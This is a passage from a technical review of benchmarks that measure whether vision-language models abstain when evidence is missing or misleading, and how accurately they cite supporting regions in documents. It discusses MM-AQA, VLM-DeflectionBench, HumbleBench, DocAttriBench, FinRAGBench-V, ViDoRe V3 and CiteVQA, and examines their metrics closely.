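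Agreement among ten replies did worse than chance on the exam-style questions, with a Matthews correlation of −0.11. Welch and colleagues recommended this method for models that reason, but they used it to separate right from wrong answers to answerable questions. Token probabilities, available only for Qwen, did not help either, because the best threshold rejected every answer.

### The gaps that models miss

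Sonnet's success also depended heavily on how the researchers made a question unanswerable. With the warning and an instruction to reason step by step, it gave NA on 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence was covered or removed, 71.4% of those with altered numbers or distorted table columns, and only 37.6% of those with contradictory evidence. The question about 2022 revenue belongs to a fourth group, which asks about times outside the document. Sonnet declined 64.8% of these and invented an answer for about one in three, but the group had only 54 questions.

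The exam-style questions show a similar pattern. Sonnet declined 78.5% of the questions rewritten to ask for something unavailable, but only 26.2% of those whose image was partly masked or cropped. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when information is obviously missing, but try to repair evidence that is damaged but still present. This fits the earlier TUBench result, in which models rejected random pictures much more easily than pictures that hid one relevant detail.

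Some of the failures on contradictory evidence are debatable. If a table gives revenue in dollars and an added caption says euros, a good assistant might report the number and point out the discrepancy. MM-AQA detects abstention by searching the reply for abstention phrases, so it would count that response as an invented answer unless the response included one.

### Missing and misleading search results

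Many document assistants search a collection and then answer from what they find. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the search goes wrong. Its benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, has 2,775 items from six existing collections of questions about images, web material and documents. It includes only questions that four open models all answered wrongly without search results and that at least one of them could answer with the right results.

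Each model was then tested under several conditions: no search results, only the correct evidence, the correct evidence plus two misleading items, and only the misleading items. The prompt recommended that models abstain when unsure. GPT-4o graded every reply as right, wrong or declined, and its grades agreed closely with human grades (kappa 0.91). The paper calls every wrong answer a hallucination, so its hallucination rate is the share of all questions in a condition that a model answered wrongly. The table shows six of the 19 models with published results.

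| Model | Correct evidence: right | Correct evidence: false NA | Mixed: right | Mixed: wrong | Misleading only: NA | Misleading only: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 61.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 51.0% | 20.5% | 76.1% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 55.2% | 31.5% | 37.4% | 22.4% | 76.3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 32.1% | 8.5% | 88.3% | 11.1% |
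| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 23.5% | 14.9% | 83.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 45.2% | 49.5% | 13.7% | 83.9% |

Models that decline more often when the evidence is bad also tend to decline more often when it is good. Claude Opus 4 rarely made a mistake, but it declined 42% of the questions for which it had the evidence it needed. This tradeoff varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM declined equally often when the evidence was misleading, but with mixed evidence Gemini got 51.0% right and GLM 37.4%.

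GPT-5 declined only 1.5% of the questions when it had no search results, far fewer than when it had misleading ones. It answered 23.7% of the questions correctly from memory, but such answers give the reader nothing to check. Moratelli and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had met the test material in training. It may also know more facts than the four open models used for filtering.

Models did worse when given more misleading search results. As the number of these results rose from one to ten, the accuracy of the open model Ovis2-16B fell from 59.8% to 35.9%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 57.6%. Mistral's accuracy halved, while its abstention rate rose by only four points. A search system that supplies ten pages may therefore do more harm than one that supplies two.

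Models had particular trouble with evidence in images. When the correct evidence was in text, Claude Opus 4 answered at least 80.8% of the questions correctly, whatever the distractors were. When it was in an image, accuracy was 35.3% with visual distractors and 28.9% with textual ones. The smaller Keye-1.5-8B fell to 0.9% with textual distractors. Moratelli and colleagues read this as misleading text overriding correct images. But Keye declined to answer 82.8% of those questions rather than answering them wrongly, so it may have ignored the images and correctly found the text unhelpful.

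### Rejecting every option on the list

Multiple-choice tests isolate one part of abstention, the ability to reject proposed answers. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built HumbleBench to test this ability. It has 22,831 questions about photographs, each with four specific options and "None of the above". GPT-4-Turbo drafted the questions from detailed annotations of the photographs, and human checkers deleted 45% of the drafts.

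The researchers tested 19 open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The best two, GLM-4.1V-Thinking and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 73.5% and 72.2%. The researchers then removed the correct option from every question that had one, so "None of the above" was always the right answer. Qwen's accuracy fell to 28.9% and GLM's to 0.06%, or about 14 questions. Several models scored zero. Random guessing would have scored at least 20%, so the models that scored near zero were avoiding the option.

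The same GLM model declined 76% of the questions with misleading evidence in VLM-DeflectionBench. The formats differ in several ways, including that VLM-DeflectionBench explicitly recommended abstention, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. But a buyer who saw only one score could not predict the other from it, and could form the wrong impression of the model.

In a second stress test, Tong and colleagues replaced every photograph with random noise. Qwen chose "None of the above" for 90.5% of the noise images, though it had usually failed to do so when a real photograph contradicted every other option. Phi-4 chose it for only 28.2% and usually picked an object, colour or position instead.

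Cambrian-8B was the exception in the first stress test, with 60.7%. It also had the lowest score on the original benchmark, 55.6%. A general tendency to choose the last option could produce both results.

### Hidden objects

In documents, the missing fact is usually a number or a sentence, but in a photograph of a room, the evidence may be hidden behind a cupboard. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use simulated rooms where they can place one object in front of another without changing anything else. A model can tell which of two objects is nearer from the clear view, for example, but not when less than 5% of the target is visible. Every prompt includes "Cannot determine" as an option, with an instruction to choose it if the image lacks enough evidence.

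About 22% of these questions were unanswerable. Precision and recall below are those of NA, and the false NA rates are calculated from them.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False NA | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 25% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% | 14% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.4% | 45.5% | 13% | 52.0% |
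| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 1% | 66.2% |

Every model here abstains with higher precision than random abstention, which would score 22%. None of the eight models in the study exceeded 55% on both measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often improve their abstention by becoming more cautious in general. This is true of GPT-4o but not of Gemini 3 Flash, which caught slightly more unanswerable questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash while giving fewer false NAs and answering more questions correctly.

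The explicit option to abstain did not prevent guessing. In a smaller check, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 56.0% of the unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the image, it abstained on only 49.3% of them, so it answered about half the questions without seeing the room.

A second set of questions asks which of two similar objects is physically larger when the camera is close to one of them, so the nearer object can look larger even if it is smaller. It is less clear whether a model should abstain on these questions, because a careful viewer might be able to allow for distance, and the researchers say that abstaining is not always required. The most common mistake was to judge by apparent size. GPT-5.4 did so on 61.1% of the questions, abstained on 16.7% and gave the true size relation on 15.6%.

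The researchers also showed this error without measuring anything. They photographed 35 pairs of objects from two positions, each nearer to a different object, and asked GPT-5-mini about each picture separately. Its answers contradicted each other for 30 pairs, each time favouring the object that looked larger. Since the objects had not changed size, at least one of the two answers for each of those pairs had to be wrong.

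### Recognizing a gap internally

Models may fail to abstain because they do not detect that something is missing, or because they detect it and answer anyway. The two failures need different remedies. He and Chen use VAD-R, their set of unedited photographs with natural gaps, to argue for the second explanation.

Part of their evidence is the effect of prompts described earlier. Models that rarely abstained when asked only to answer could identify most unanswerable questions when asked whether they were answerable, though with many false NAs. The video results from TRAPSBench support the same conclusion, since adding one sentence that permitted "I don't know" made GPT-5 abstain far more often with few extra false NAs. It would be difficult for GPT-5 to change so much and so selectively if it had no information about which videos lacked an outcome.

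He and Chen also recorded Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hidden state just before it started its reply to each training question. They averaged these states separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and they scored each new question by how far its hidden state lies along this direction.

To measure how well the scores separate the two groups, they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance is 50%. They found the direction using prompts that asked whether a question was answerable, then applied it to hidden states from ordinary answering. The AUROC was 90.0%, close to the 92.0% for the answerability prompts. So even when Qwen was about to answer as usual, its hidden states contained information that separated most answerable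 questions from unanswerable ones.

This does not establish that Qwen was using that information. The researchers supplied the labels and found the direction, and a model does not necessarily use everything that researchers can extract from its hidden states. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own probes. The direction might also track something that only correlates with unanswerable questions in VAD-R, such as the kind of detail they ask about.

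He and Chen's later results give some reason to suspect this. They trained a model to recognize unanswerable questions, combining a classifier on its hidden states with its own output probabilities. Its AUROC was 93.0% on new questions from VAD-R, but 57.2% on TUBench and 57.7% on UNK-VQA, not far above chance. The model had not learned to recognize missing evidence in general.

In another test, they trained the model to match its internal scores during ordinary answering to those from the judgement prompt. The model then decided correctly whether to answer or abstain on 77.3% of 300 questions, compared with 76.7% after fine-tuning alone, a difference of two questions. Strengthening the signal therefore had almost no effect on the model's decisions. *Dr. No* steers internal features, which is a more direct test than a probe because a feature must have some influence on the decision if altering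 it changes the abstention rate.

Failures on misleading camera angles look like the first kind of failure. When Zhang and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they could easily recover which object looked larger, but their accuracy was close to chance for which object was actually larger. A prompt cannot elicit the true size if the model never worked it out.

### Reasoning and size

AbstentionBench, a text-only benchmark, is the usual evidence that more reasoning can make abstention worse. Madhusudhan and colleagues cite its finding that training models to reason reduced abstention, while larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. They say MM-AQA supports both findings, but the support is weak because they tested each model at one size and varied only whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

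That instruction made little difference. On documents under ordinary instructions, justified NA went from 17.0% to 15.7% for Sonnet, from 2.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5, and from 3.6% to 4.8% for Qwen. With the warning, Sonnet gained 3.5 points and the other two each lost about two. Reasoning specifically about whether the evidence was present had a much larger effect in Sonnet's exam-style results.

HumbleBench comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning training, since it includes two reasoning models and the general models they were built from. R1-Onevision scored 66.9%, five points below its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and was also worse at rejecting the options for noise images (83.4% against 90.5%). LLaVA-CoT scored 66.8%, slightly above its base model, Llama 3.2, at 65.3%. These opposite results neither confirm nor refute the text-only finding. The main HumbleBench score also mixes recognizing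 objects with rejecting false options, so a change in either could explain the differences.

Tong and colleagues report that size did not determine the ranking, and that a 4-billion-parameter model beat several models two or three times as large. Because those models also differed in training, comparisons within one family are more informative. VLM-DeflectionBench has two for open models. When only misleading evidence was available, NA rose from 35.9% for the 9-billion-parameter InternVL3 to 55.2% for the 38-billion-parameter version, while false NA with correct evidence rose from 7.7% to 13.2%. For Ovis2, NA rose from 24.2% at 16 billion parameters to 38.7% at 34 billion, and false NA rose from 4.2% to 6.7%. Both larger versions also answered slightly more questions correctly when given the correct evidence.

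So size helped here, contrary to the text-only result. It helped less in the simulated rooms, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL abstained on 45.5% of the unanswerable questions about hidden objects and the 7-billion version on 42.0%. The larger model abstained less often than the smaller one on misleading viewpoints.

### What each gain in abstention costs

The next table compares ways of increasing abstention. The figures before and after each arrow come from the same test, but the rows use different questions, so they should not be ranked against each other. VLM-DeflectionBench measures NA answers with only misleading evidence and right answers with mixed evidence.

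| Change | Test and model | NA on unanswerable questions | Right answers on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict refusal prompt | VLM-DeflectionBench, Ovis2-16B | 5.7% → 62.3% | 57.9% → 50.9% |
| Strict refusal prompt | VLM-DeflectionBench, Keye-1.5-8B | 21.0% → 77.2% | 58.7% → 36.2% |
| Strict refusal prompt | VLM-DeflectionBench, Mistral Small 3.1 | 57.6% → 98.2% | 57.7% → 9.2% |
| Strict refusal prompt | VLM-DeflectionBench, Claude Opus 4 | 87.5% → 92.2% | 37.7% → 32.0% |
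| Prompt to check the view first | Hidden objects, GPT-5-mini | 8.4% → 30.4% | 66.2% → 54.7% |
| Prompt to check the view first | Hidden objects, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% → 52.7% | 56.8% → 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.3% → 94.7% | 53.1% → 74.6% |

The same prompt can affect models very differently. The strict prompt, which required a refusal unless the evidence fully supported the answer, raised Ovis2's NA rate by 57 points and lowered its accuracy by seven. It raised Mistral's NA rate by 41 points, but Mistral lost nearly all its right answers. Moratelli and colleagues call prompting "a powerful but blunt tool". However, the milder standard prompt, which only recommended abstaining when unsure, raised Ovis2's NA rate to 24.2% and its accuracy to 61.1%.

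Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task, is the only change in the table that improved both figures. Zhang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the part of Qwen that processes images unchanged. The test rooms were new, but the same software generated them and the training rooms, so the gain may be smaller on photographs. On the misleading viewpoints, the tuned model stopped relying on apparent size, but it abstained in 86.2% of cases and gave the true relation in 13.8%. All the published percentages for these cases are multiples of 1/29, so the test may have included as few as 29 of them.

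On questions about viewpoint, better evidence helped more than extra caution. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a second picture from a neutral position raised its correct answers from 25% to 51%, while a map of distances raised them only to 33%. When an assistant can ask for another picture, doing so is therefore better than answering NA.

He and Chen fine-tuned models on 1,226 VAD-R questions, each with a written explanation of why the photograph does or does not contain the answer. Their method, Rep2Act, has the model choose whether to answer or abstain before it writes anything else. The choice is based on the average of two scores, one from a classifier applied to the model's hidden state and one from the model itself. Training also rewards a clear gap between the model's scores for the two options and an explanation that fits the choice.

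Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of correct decisions about whether to answer from 56.7% to 86.3% on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The published precision and recall imply that the trained model declined roughly 14% of the answerable questions and answered about the same share of the unanswerable ones. Judging by the average for open models, it probably declined almost no answerable questions before training. Its scores on three ordinary tests of image questions fell by less than half a point, so the training did little damage on answerable questions from other sources.

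The gain carried over poorly to other kinds of unanswerable question. Correct decisions rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. A document assistant would probably need training on documents with missing years to detect that a year is missing.

Rewarding only the decision to answer or abstain can also produce NAs for the wrong reason. He and Chen tested an earlier method that detects unanswerable questions and then forces the reply to begin by calling the question unanswerable. On VAD-R, it made the right decision 81.3% of the time. When they also required a correct answer, or a valid explanation of what the photograph lacked, it scored 26.0%, below the untrained model's 30.0%.

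## How a cited region is compared with the evidence

Grading a citation requires knowing what the model should have cited and how closely the citation must match it. Both depend on how precise a citation the benchmark calls for.

### From whole documents to single rows

A citation for "$4.8 million" can name anything from the annual report to one row of a table.

| Level | Citation | What the reader still has to do |
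|---|---|---|
| Document | The annual report | Search the whole file |
| Page | Page 12 | Find the figure on the page |
| Item on a list | Extract 7 of the 20 supplied | Find the row and column in the extract |
| Layout element | A box around the revenue table | Find the row and column in the table |
| Free box | A box around the revenue row | Compare the number, and look above for the year |

Ma and colleagues describe MAVIS as a benchmark of long answers in which each sentence has its own citation, but the citation identifies only a retrieved document, not a region within it.

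*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents MMDocRAG, in which the model receives 15 or 20 numbered extracts from a long document, including paragraphs, tables and figures, and cites its evidence by number. On average, 2.7 of the extracts support the answer, and the rest are irrelevant but resemble the question or answer. A program compares the cited numbers with the correct ones, so nobody has to decide where a region ends. Two groups of annotators who labelled the same 500 questions reached an F1 of about 90% against each other. The best of 60 models, GPT-4.1, reached 70.2%. Citing all 20 extracts every time would give perfect recall but an F1 of only about 24%, if text and images are pooled. Because the supporting extracts are always among those supplied, this score doesn't measure whether a model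 could find them in the full document.

Citing a region that supports the answer is much harder than citing a page that does. In *FinRAGBench-V*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested both on financial documents, using a judge model to decide whether the cited material supported the answer. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's cited pages supported its answer 92% of the time, and its cited regions 61% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 93% and 34%. Both models are now old, but a benchmark that checked only pages would have scored them about the same.

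### Measuring overlap

The usual way to compare two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Many benchmarks count a citation as correct if its IoU with the evidence region is above 0.5.

Suppose the revenue table runs from (100, 100) to (300, 200) on a page image. It is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, so its area is 20,000 square pixels. If a model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far right, the two boxes share 150 × 100 = 15,000 square pixels and together cover 25,000. The IoU is 0.6, so the citation passes. If the model instead boxes only the revenue row, at full width and 40 pixels high, the shared area is 8,000 and the combined area is 20,000. The IoU is 0.4, so the citation fails even though the row contains the answer.

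The box that passes may be less useful than the other, because it cuts off the left quarter of the table, where the row names are. A box shifted 50 pixels to the left would also score 0.6 but could cut off the 2024 column. Zhao and colleagues also object that a box can have a high IoU while missing key information, and they add that blank space inside a box affects the score.

A prompt can prevent some of these failures by specifying how large a region to cite. Zhao and colleagues tell models to mark a full graph or paragraph instead of a specific number. Without such an instruction, a model that boxes the row loses the point, even though the row is a reasonable region to cite.

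A model can also find the right evidence but score badly because its coordinates are read on the wrong scale. De Grandis and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 use a scale from 0 to 1,000. On a page image 2,000 pixels square, a perfect box around the example table would be (50, 50) to (150, 100) on the second scale. If a program reads those numbers as pixels, the box shares no area with the table and the IoU is 0. De Grandis and colleagues therefore use different prompts and conversion programs for different model families.

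### Counting boxes

When a model can cite several boxes, the benchmark has to match them to the evidence regions. De Grandis and colleagues pair boxes in descending order of IoU and accept a pair if its IoU is above 0.5. Box precision is the share of cited boxes that match an evidence region, and box recall is the share of evidence regions that a cited box matches. Box F1 is the harmonic mean of box precision and box recall.

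Extra boxes can raise recall but lower precision. If there is one evidence region, a model that cites only the right box gets 100% on both. If it also cites four wrong boxes, recall is still 100%, but precision falls to 20% and F1 to 33%.

F1 doesn't fully remove the incentive to cite too much. Suppose a model has narrowed the evidence down to five equally likely elements. If it cites one, its expected F1 is 20%. If it cites all five, its F1 is always 33%, so it scores better by giving the reader five places to check.

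Qwen3-VL-2B shows why recall alone is misleading. When De Grandis and colleagues prompted it for an answer and a box, its average recall was 21.5%, higher than the 15.6% of the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. But its precision was 4.9%, compared with 14.3% for the 8B model. The published scores imply that it returned roughly three to six boxes for each evidence region on six of the seven test sets. Many of its replies contained several regions and no answer.

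One-to-one matching also penalizes a model for dividing the evidence differently. If the model covers the revenue table with three boxes, each a third of the table, every box has an IoU of about 0.33 and fails. Merging the boxes before measuring the overlap would give an IoU of 1.

### Evidence marked by hand

*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) merges boxes in this way. The benchmark has 3,099 queries about 26,000 pages, and 76 people with relevant expertise drew boxes freely around whatever supported an answer. Where two or three of them had marked the same page for the same query, the researchers merged each person's boxes into one zone and compared the zones.

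The average IoU between annotators was only 0.50. The average F1, calculated here from areas, not box counts, was 0.60. If every pair of zones had an IoU of 0.50, every F1 would be 0.67, so the lower average means agreement varied from pair to pair. Annotators typically agreed on the relevant content but differed on how much to include. Some drew tight boxes, and others added the surrounding context. Many of these experts would fail a strict 0.5 threshold if graded against a colleague.

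Annotators disagree about evidence regions because the boundaries are often unclear, not because they draw carelessly. One person may reasonably include a table's title and column headings while another marks only the row. When the target has visible edges, as a button does, people draw similar boxes. In *MedSPOT* (2026), a test of finding controls in medical software, three people independently boxed the same interface elements. Their mean IoU was 0.874, and every frame reached at least 0.50.

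Loison and colleagues allow for this by comparing each model with every annotator separately and keeping the best score. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B still had an F1 of only 0.089, and Gemini 3 Pro 0.065. The human score of 0.60 is averaged over pairs instead of taken from the best match, so the comparison favours the models and the real gap is probably wider.

Part of the gap comes from pages that the models left unmarked. Qwen marked about 40% of the pages that people had marked, and Gemini marked about 37%. The paper reports these shares as only 16–17%, but its table gives those figures as shares of all pages. People marked about 43% of all pages, and Qwen marked 17% that people had also marked, which is about 40% of the human-marked pages. If the models' boxes on those shared pages had matched people's boxes as well as two people's boxes match each other, the models' overall F1 would have been somewhere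 near 0.2. Their boxes must therefore have matched less well than that.

Handwriting seems to make the task harder for both people and models. For *NoTeS-Bank* (Pal, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), a team of mostly undergraduates wrote questions about handwritten science notes and boxed the evidence. Other people who knew the subjects then answered the questions and marked their own evidence. Their boxes had an average IoU of 0.40 with the reference boxes, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.019. The models also answered poorly, with the best scoring 28 out of 100 for similarity to the reference answer, compared with 61 for people. But a mistake in the coordinate scale would also produce location scores this close to zero, so they are weak evidence of how well the models found the right line.

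### Evidence chosen by masking

A layout parser, a program that divides a page into paragraphs, tables, pictures and other elements, can draw the boxes instead. This makes their size consistent but doesn't show which element supports the answer. CiteVQA and DocAttriBench both determine that by hiding elements and testing the effect on a model.

For DocAttriBench, De Grandis and colleagues first use a parser called Docling to find the elements on the page. Because many source datasets have very short answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rewrites them as sentences. The same model then reads the page and the question and assigns a probability to each token of the reference answer. These probabilities give the perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the answer. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

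exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N).

The program calculates the perplexity with the whole page visible, then covers one element at a time and recalculates it. An element's score is the logarithm of the perplexity with the element covered, minus the logarithm of the perplexity with the whole page visible. In an invented example for "$4.8 million", every token has the same probability to keep the arithmetic simple. If that probability is 0.8 with the whole page visible, the perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

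| Element covered | Probability of each token | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.25 | – |
| Revenue table | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.69 |
| Employee chart | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| Page heading | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

The program chooses the element with the highest score, here the table. It discards the question if that score is below 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the typical token probability. It also discards the question if the best element leads the second-best by less than 0.1.

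To check the method, three people marked every valid evidence region in 100 examples from each source dataset. A machine label counted as correct if it matched any of these regions. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the scorer, accuracy ranged from 58% to 91% across the datasets before filtering. Filtering out unclear cases raised the range to 88% to 97%.

Some of the remaining questions have wrong reference answers. The checkers marked these answers, and De Grandis and colleagues recalculated accuracy with all of them counted as errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that built the dataset, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 88.0% on the DocVQA questions. Its recalculated accuracy on the LongDocURL questions was 74.6%.

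In a second check, the researchers covered the chosen region to see whether this affected a model they had not used to choose it. InternVL2.5-8B assigned the reference answer a lower probability in 88.9% of 1,600 examples. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.71, compared with 0.18 when they covered a random region of the same size, and rose slightly when they covered everything except the chosen region. The results were even stronger for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as expected, because the dataset keeps only regions that affect Qwen in this way. The InternVL result is therefore better evidence that the regions contain what is needed to answer.

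For 8,324 of the 10,535 test questions (79%), masking checks an existing label instead of creating one. These questions come from three source datasets that already had evidence boxes: VisualMRC, VISA and LongDocURL. De Grandis and colleagues keep such a question if covering its box gives a score above 0.1. The check is needed because they found the wrong box in 23 of 100 examples from Paper-VISA, a part of VISA whose questions a model wrote.

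### When the same fact appears twice

A masking label works only if the answer depends on one place on the page. Suppose a paragraph under the table also gives 2024 revenue as $4.8 million. When the program covers either one, the model can still read the other. The typical token probability might fall from 0.80 to 0.76 with the table covered and to 0.77 with the paragraph covered, for scores of 0.05 and 0.04. Both scores are below 0.1, so the program discards the question even though the answer appears in two places.

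Annual reports often repeat their most important figures in a summary, a table and a note. Removing questions about those figures is a sensible way to avoid unfair labels, but the benchmark then doesn't test a choice that document assistants often have to make, such as whether to cite the audited table or the chairman's letter.

The filter can also accept an unfair label. If the paragraph is in small print that Qwen reads badly, covering the table could still raise perplexity sharply. The program would then label only the table as evidence, and a model that reads the paragraph correctly and cites it would fail. The human check only partly addresses this problem, because it accepts a machine label that matches any valid region and doesn't count the other valid regions missing from the answer key.

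Answers that need two regions have the opposite problem. If the revenue is in the table and the number of employees in the chart, a question about revenue per employee depends on both. Covering either could raise the perplexity by a similar amount, so neither would lead by 0.1 and the program would discard the question. De Grandis and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is less useful where the evidence is spread over several regions.

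### Sixteen models on DocAttriBench

De Grandis and colleagues tested sixteen open models. Fifteen are general-purpose, and one, VISA-7B, was trained to cite regions. The table below shows some of these models and a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that the researchers fine-tuned on DocAttriBench. The figures are unweighted averages over the seven test sets. The last column shows the share of questions on which both the answer score and box F1 were above 0.5.

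| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64% | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61% | 14% | 9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60% | 15% | 8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 53% | 1% | 1% |
| VISA-7B | 54% | 48% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 59% | 66% | 37% |

The general-purpose models differ much more in their citations than in their answers. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B differ by four points on answer accuracy but by 25 points on boxes.

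For Qwen3-VL-32B, a matching box also doesn't seem to make a correct answer more likely. The model gave both a correct answer and a matching box on 26% of the questions, which is about 64% of 40%, the share one would expect if the two were unrelated. This calculation is approximate because answers can earn partial credit.

Qwen3-VL-32B, the best general-purpose model, had a box F1 of 40% when it had to produce both an answer and a box. Its F1 rose to 44% when it only had to box the evidence, and to 47% when it was also given the correct answer. Producing an answer and a box together therefore accounts for only a small part of the difficulty, since the model still missed the reference region more than half the time when given the answer.

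Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's box F1 from 15% to 66%, with almost no change in answer accuracy. Some of this gain may come from learning how Docling and the source datasets draw their boxes rather than from finding evidence better. The original prompts explained how to box different kinds of element, but an untrained model that found the right table and consistently left out its title row could still lose points that training would recover. Scoring the same citations with a lower IoU threshold, or with a method that ignores box edges, would help separate the two effects.

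### Asking a judge to look at the region

A judge model can look at the cited region and decide whether it supports the answer. Zhao and colleagues do this in FinRAGBench-V, and DocScope also has a region judge. With this method, researchers don't have to mark the evidence for each question, and a model can cite any copy of a fact that appears more than once.

In FinRAGBench-V, a program crops the cited regions from the page, and GPT-4o judges, yes or no, whether they support the answer. Recall is 1 if the regions together support the answer and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of cited regions that are relevant. A region is irrelevant if it can't support the answer alone and the other regions are sufficient without it. For a question about revenue, a model that cites the revenue table and the employee chart would have a precision of 50%. If it cites the table and a paragraph that repeats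 the revenue number, both regions are relevant and precision is 100%.

The two methods can give opposite results on the same citation. The table below assumes a page image of 600 by 800 pixels. Its last column gives the judge's likely replies, not measured ones.

| Citation for "$4.8 million" | IoU with the table | Above 0.5? | Would a judge accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, box 50 pixels too far left | 0.6 | Yes | No, if the 2024 column is cut off |
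| Revenue row only | 0.4 | No | Probably, though the year headings are missing |
| Whole page | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| Paragraph that repeats the figure | 0 | No | Yes |
| A different item that also cost $4.8 million | 0 | No | Yes, unless it sees the question |

The judge does better on the first two rows and on the repeated fact. But it may accept the whole page, because precision in FinRAGBench-V depends on the number of regions, not their size. A model could get full marks for citing whole pages instead of specific regions. Reporting the average area of the cited regions would expose this.

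The last row is a risk because the judge's prompt in FinRAGBench-V contains the model's answer but not the question. For a short answer such as a number, the judge can check that the number appears in the region but not that it is, say, revenue for 2024. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o answered 33% correctly, but the judge marked 61% of its answers as supported by the cited regions, so at least 28% were wrong and still counted as supported. Some of these verdicts may have been fair, as when a model wrongly answers "$4.1 million" and boxes a revenue table that contains that number. In other cases, the judge may have accepted a region that didn't support the answer. The published totals don't show how many verdicts were of each kind.

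Zhao and colleagues compared the judge with people on citations from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They calculated the citations' IoU with hand-drawn reference boxes, and they had people rate each citation from 0 to 5 for relevance, position and unnecessary content. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.65 with IoU and 0.68 with the human ratings. Four other judge models did somewhat worse, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.65.

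How the region is shown to the judge matters more than which of these models is the judge. When GPT-4o received the whole page with the cited region outlined in red, the correlations fell to 0.07 and 0.12. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra visual content. A likely explanation is that the judge found the answer elsewhere on the page and answered yes regardless of where the red box was. Cropping prevents this, but it also hides headings just outside the box.

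Even with a correlation of 0.68, the judge and the human ratings can disagree on many individual citations. The judge could also be too lenient, because a judge that accepts too many citations can still tend to rate the better ones higher. The comparison doesn't include the correlation between IoU and the human ratings, so it doesn't show that the judge agrees with people better than IoU does.

GPT-4o is also one of the models being graded. GPT-4o and GPT-4V had the two highest region recalls on the Chinese questions, both about 61%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 32%. The difference may be real, but the human comparison covered only Qwen's citations, so it can't show whether GPT-4o judges its own more generously. Evaluators could test this directly by giving the judge regions known to be wrong, such as the employee chart for a revenue figure, and publishing how often it accepts them for each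 model's answers.

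## Correct answers with wrong citations

Separate averages for answers and citations do not show how often both are right on the same question. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and cites the right region on 40%, both could be right on as few as 0% or as many as 40% of questions. CiteVQA, which Ma and colleagues presented in May 2026, scores the two together. All 20 models they tested often gave correct answers with citations that did not support them.

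### Finding the crucial evidence

CiteVQA has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs, 451 in English and 260 in Chinese. For 987 questions, the model receives one document. For 487, it receives several documents, only one of which contains the evidence. For the other 423, the evidence is spread over more than one document.

Models did nearly all the work of building the benchmark. The layout parser MinerU divided every page into elements. A strong model, such as Gemini 3 Flash, searched these elements for related facts and collected them in an evidence package. A model then turned the package into a question and answer, following templates drawn from real question sets. Ma and colleagues removed questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without any document.

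Suppose the question is what a company's revenue per employee was in 2024, and the package contains the revenue table, the employee chart and a paragraph about the company's growth. The program hides one element at a time and asks a model the question again. The model cannot work out the answer if either the table or the chart is hidden, so both are crucial evidence. It can still answer without the paragraph, which is therefore supplementary. This method can handle answers that need two regions, unlike the filter that De Grandis and colleagues use.

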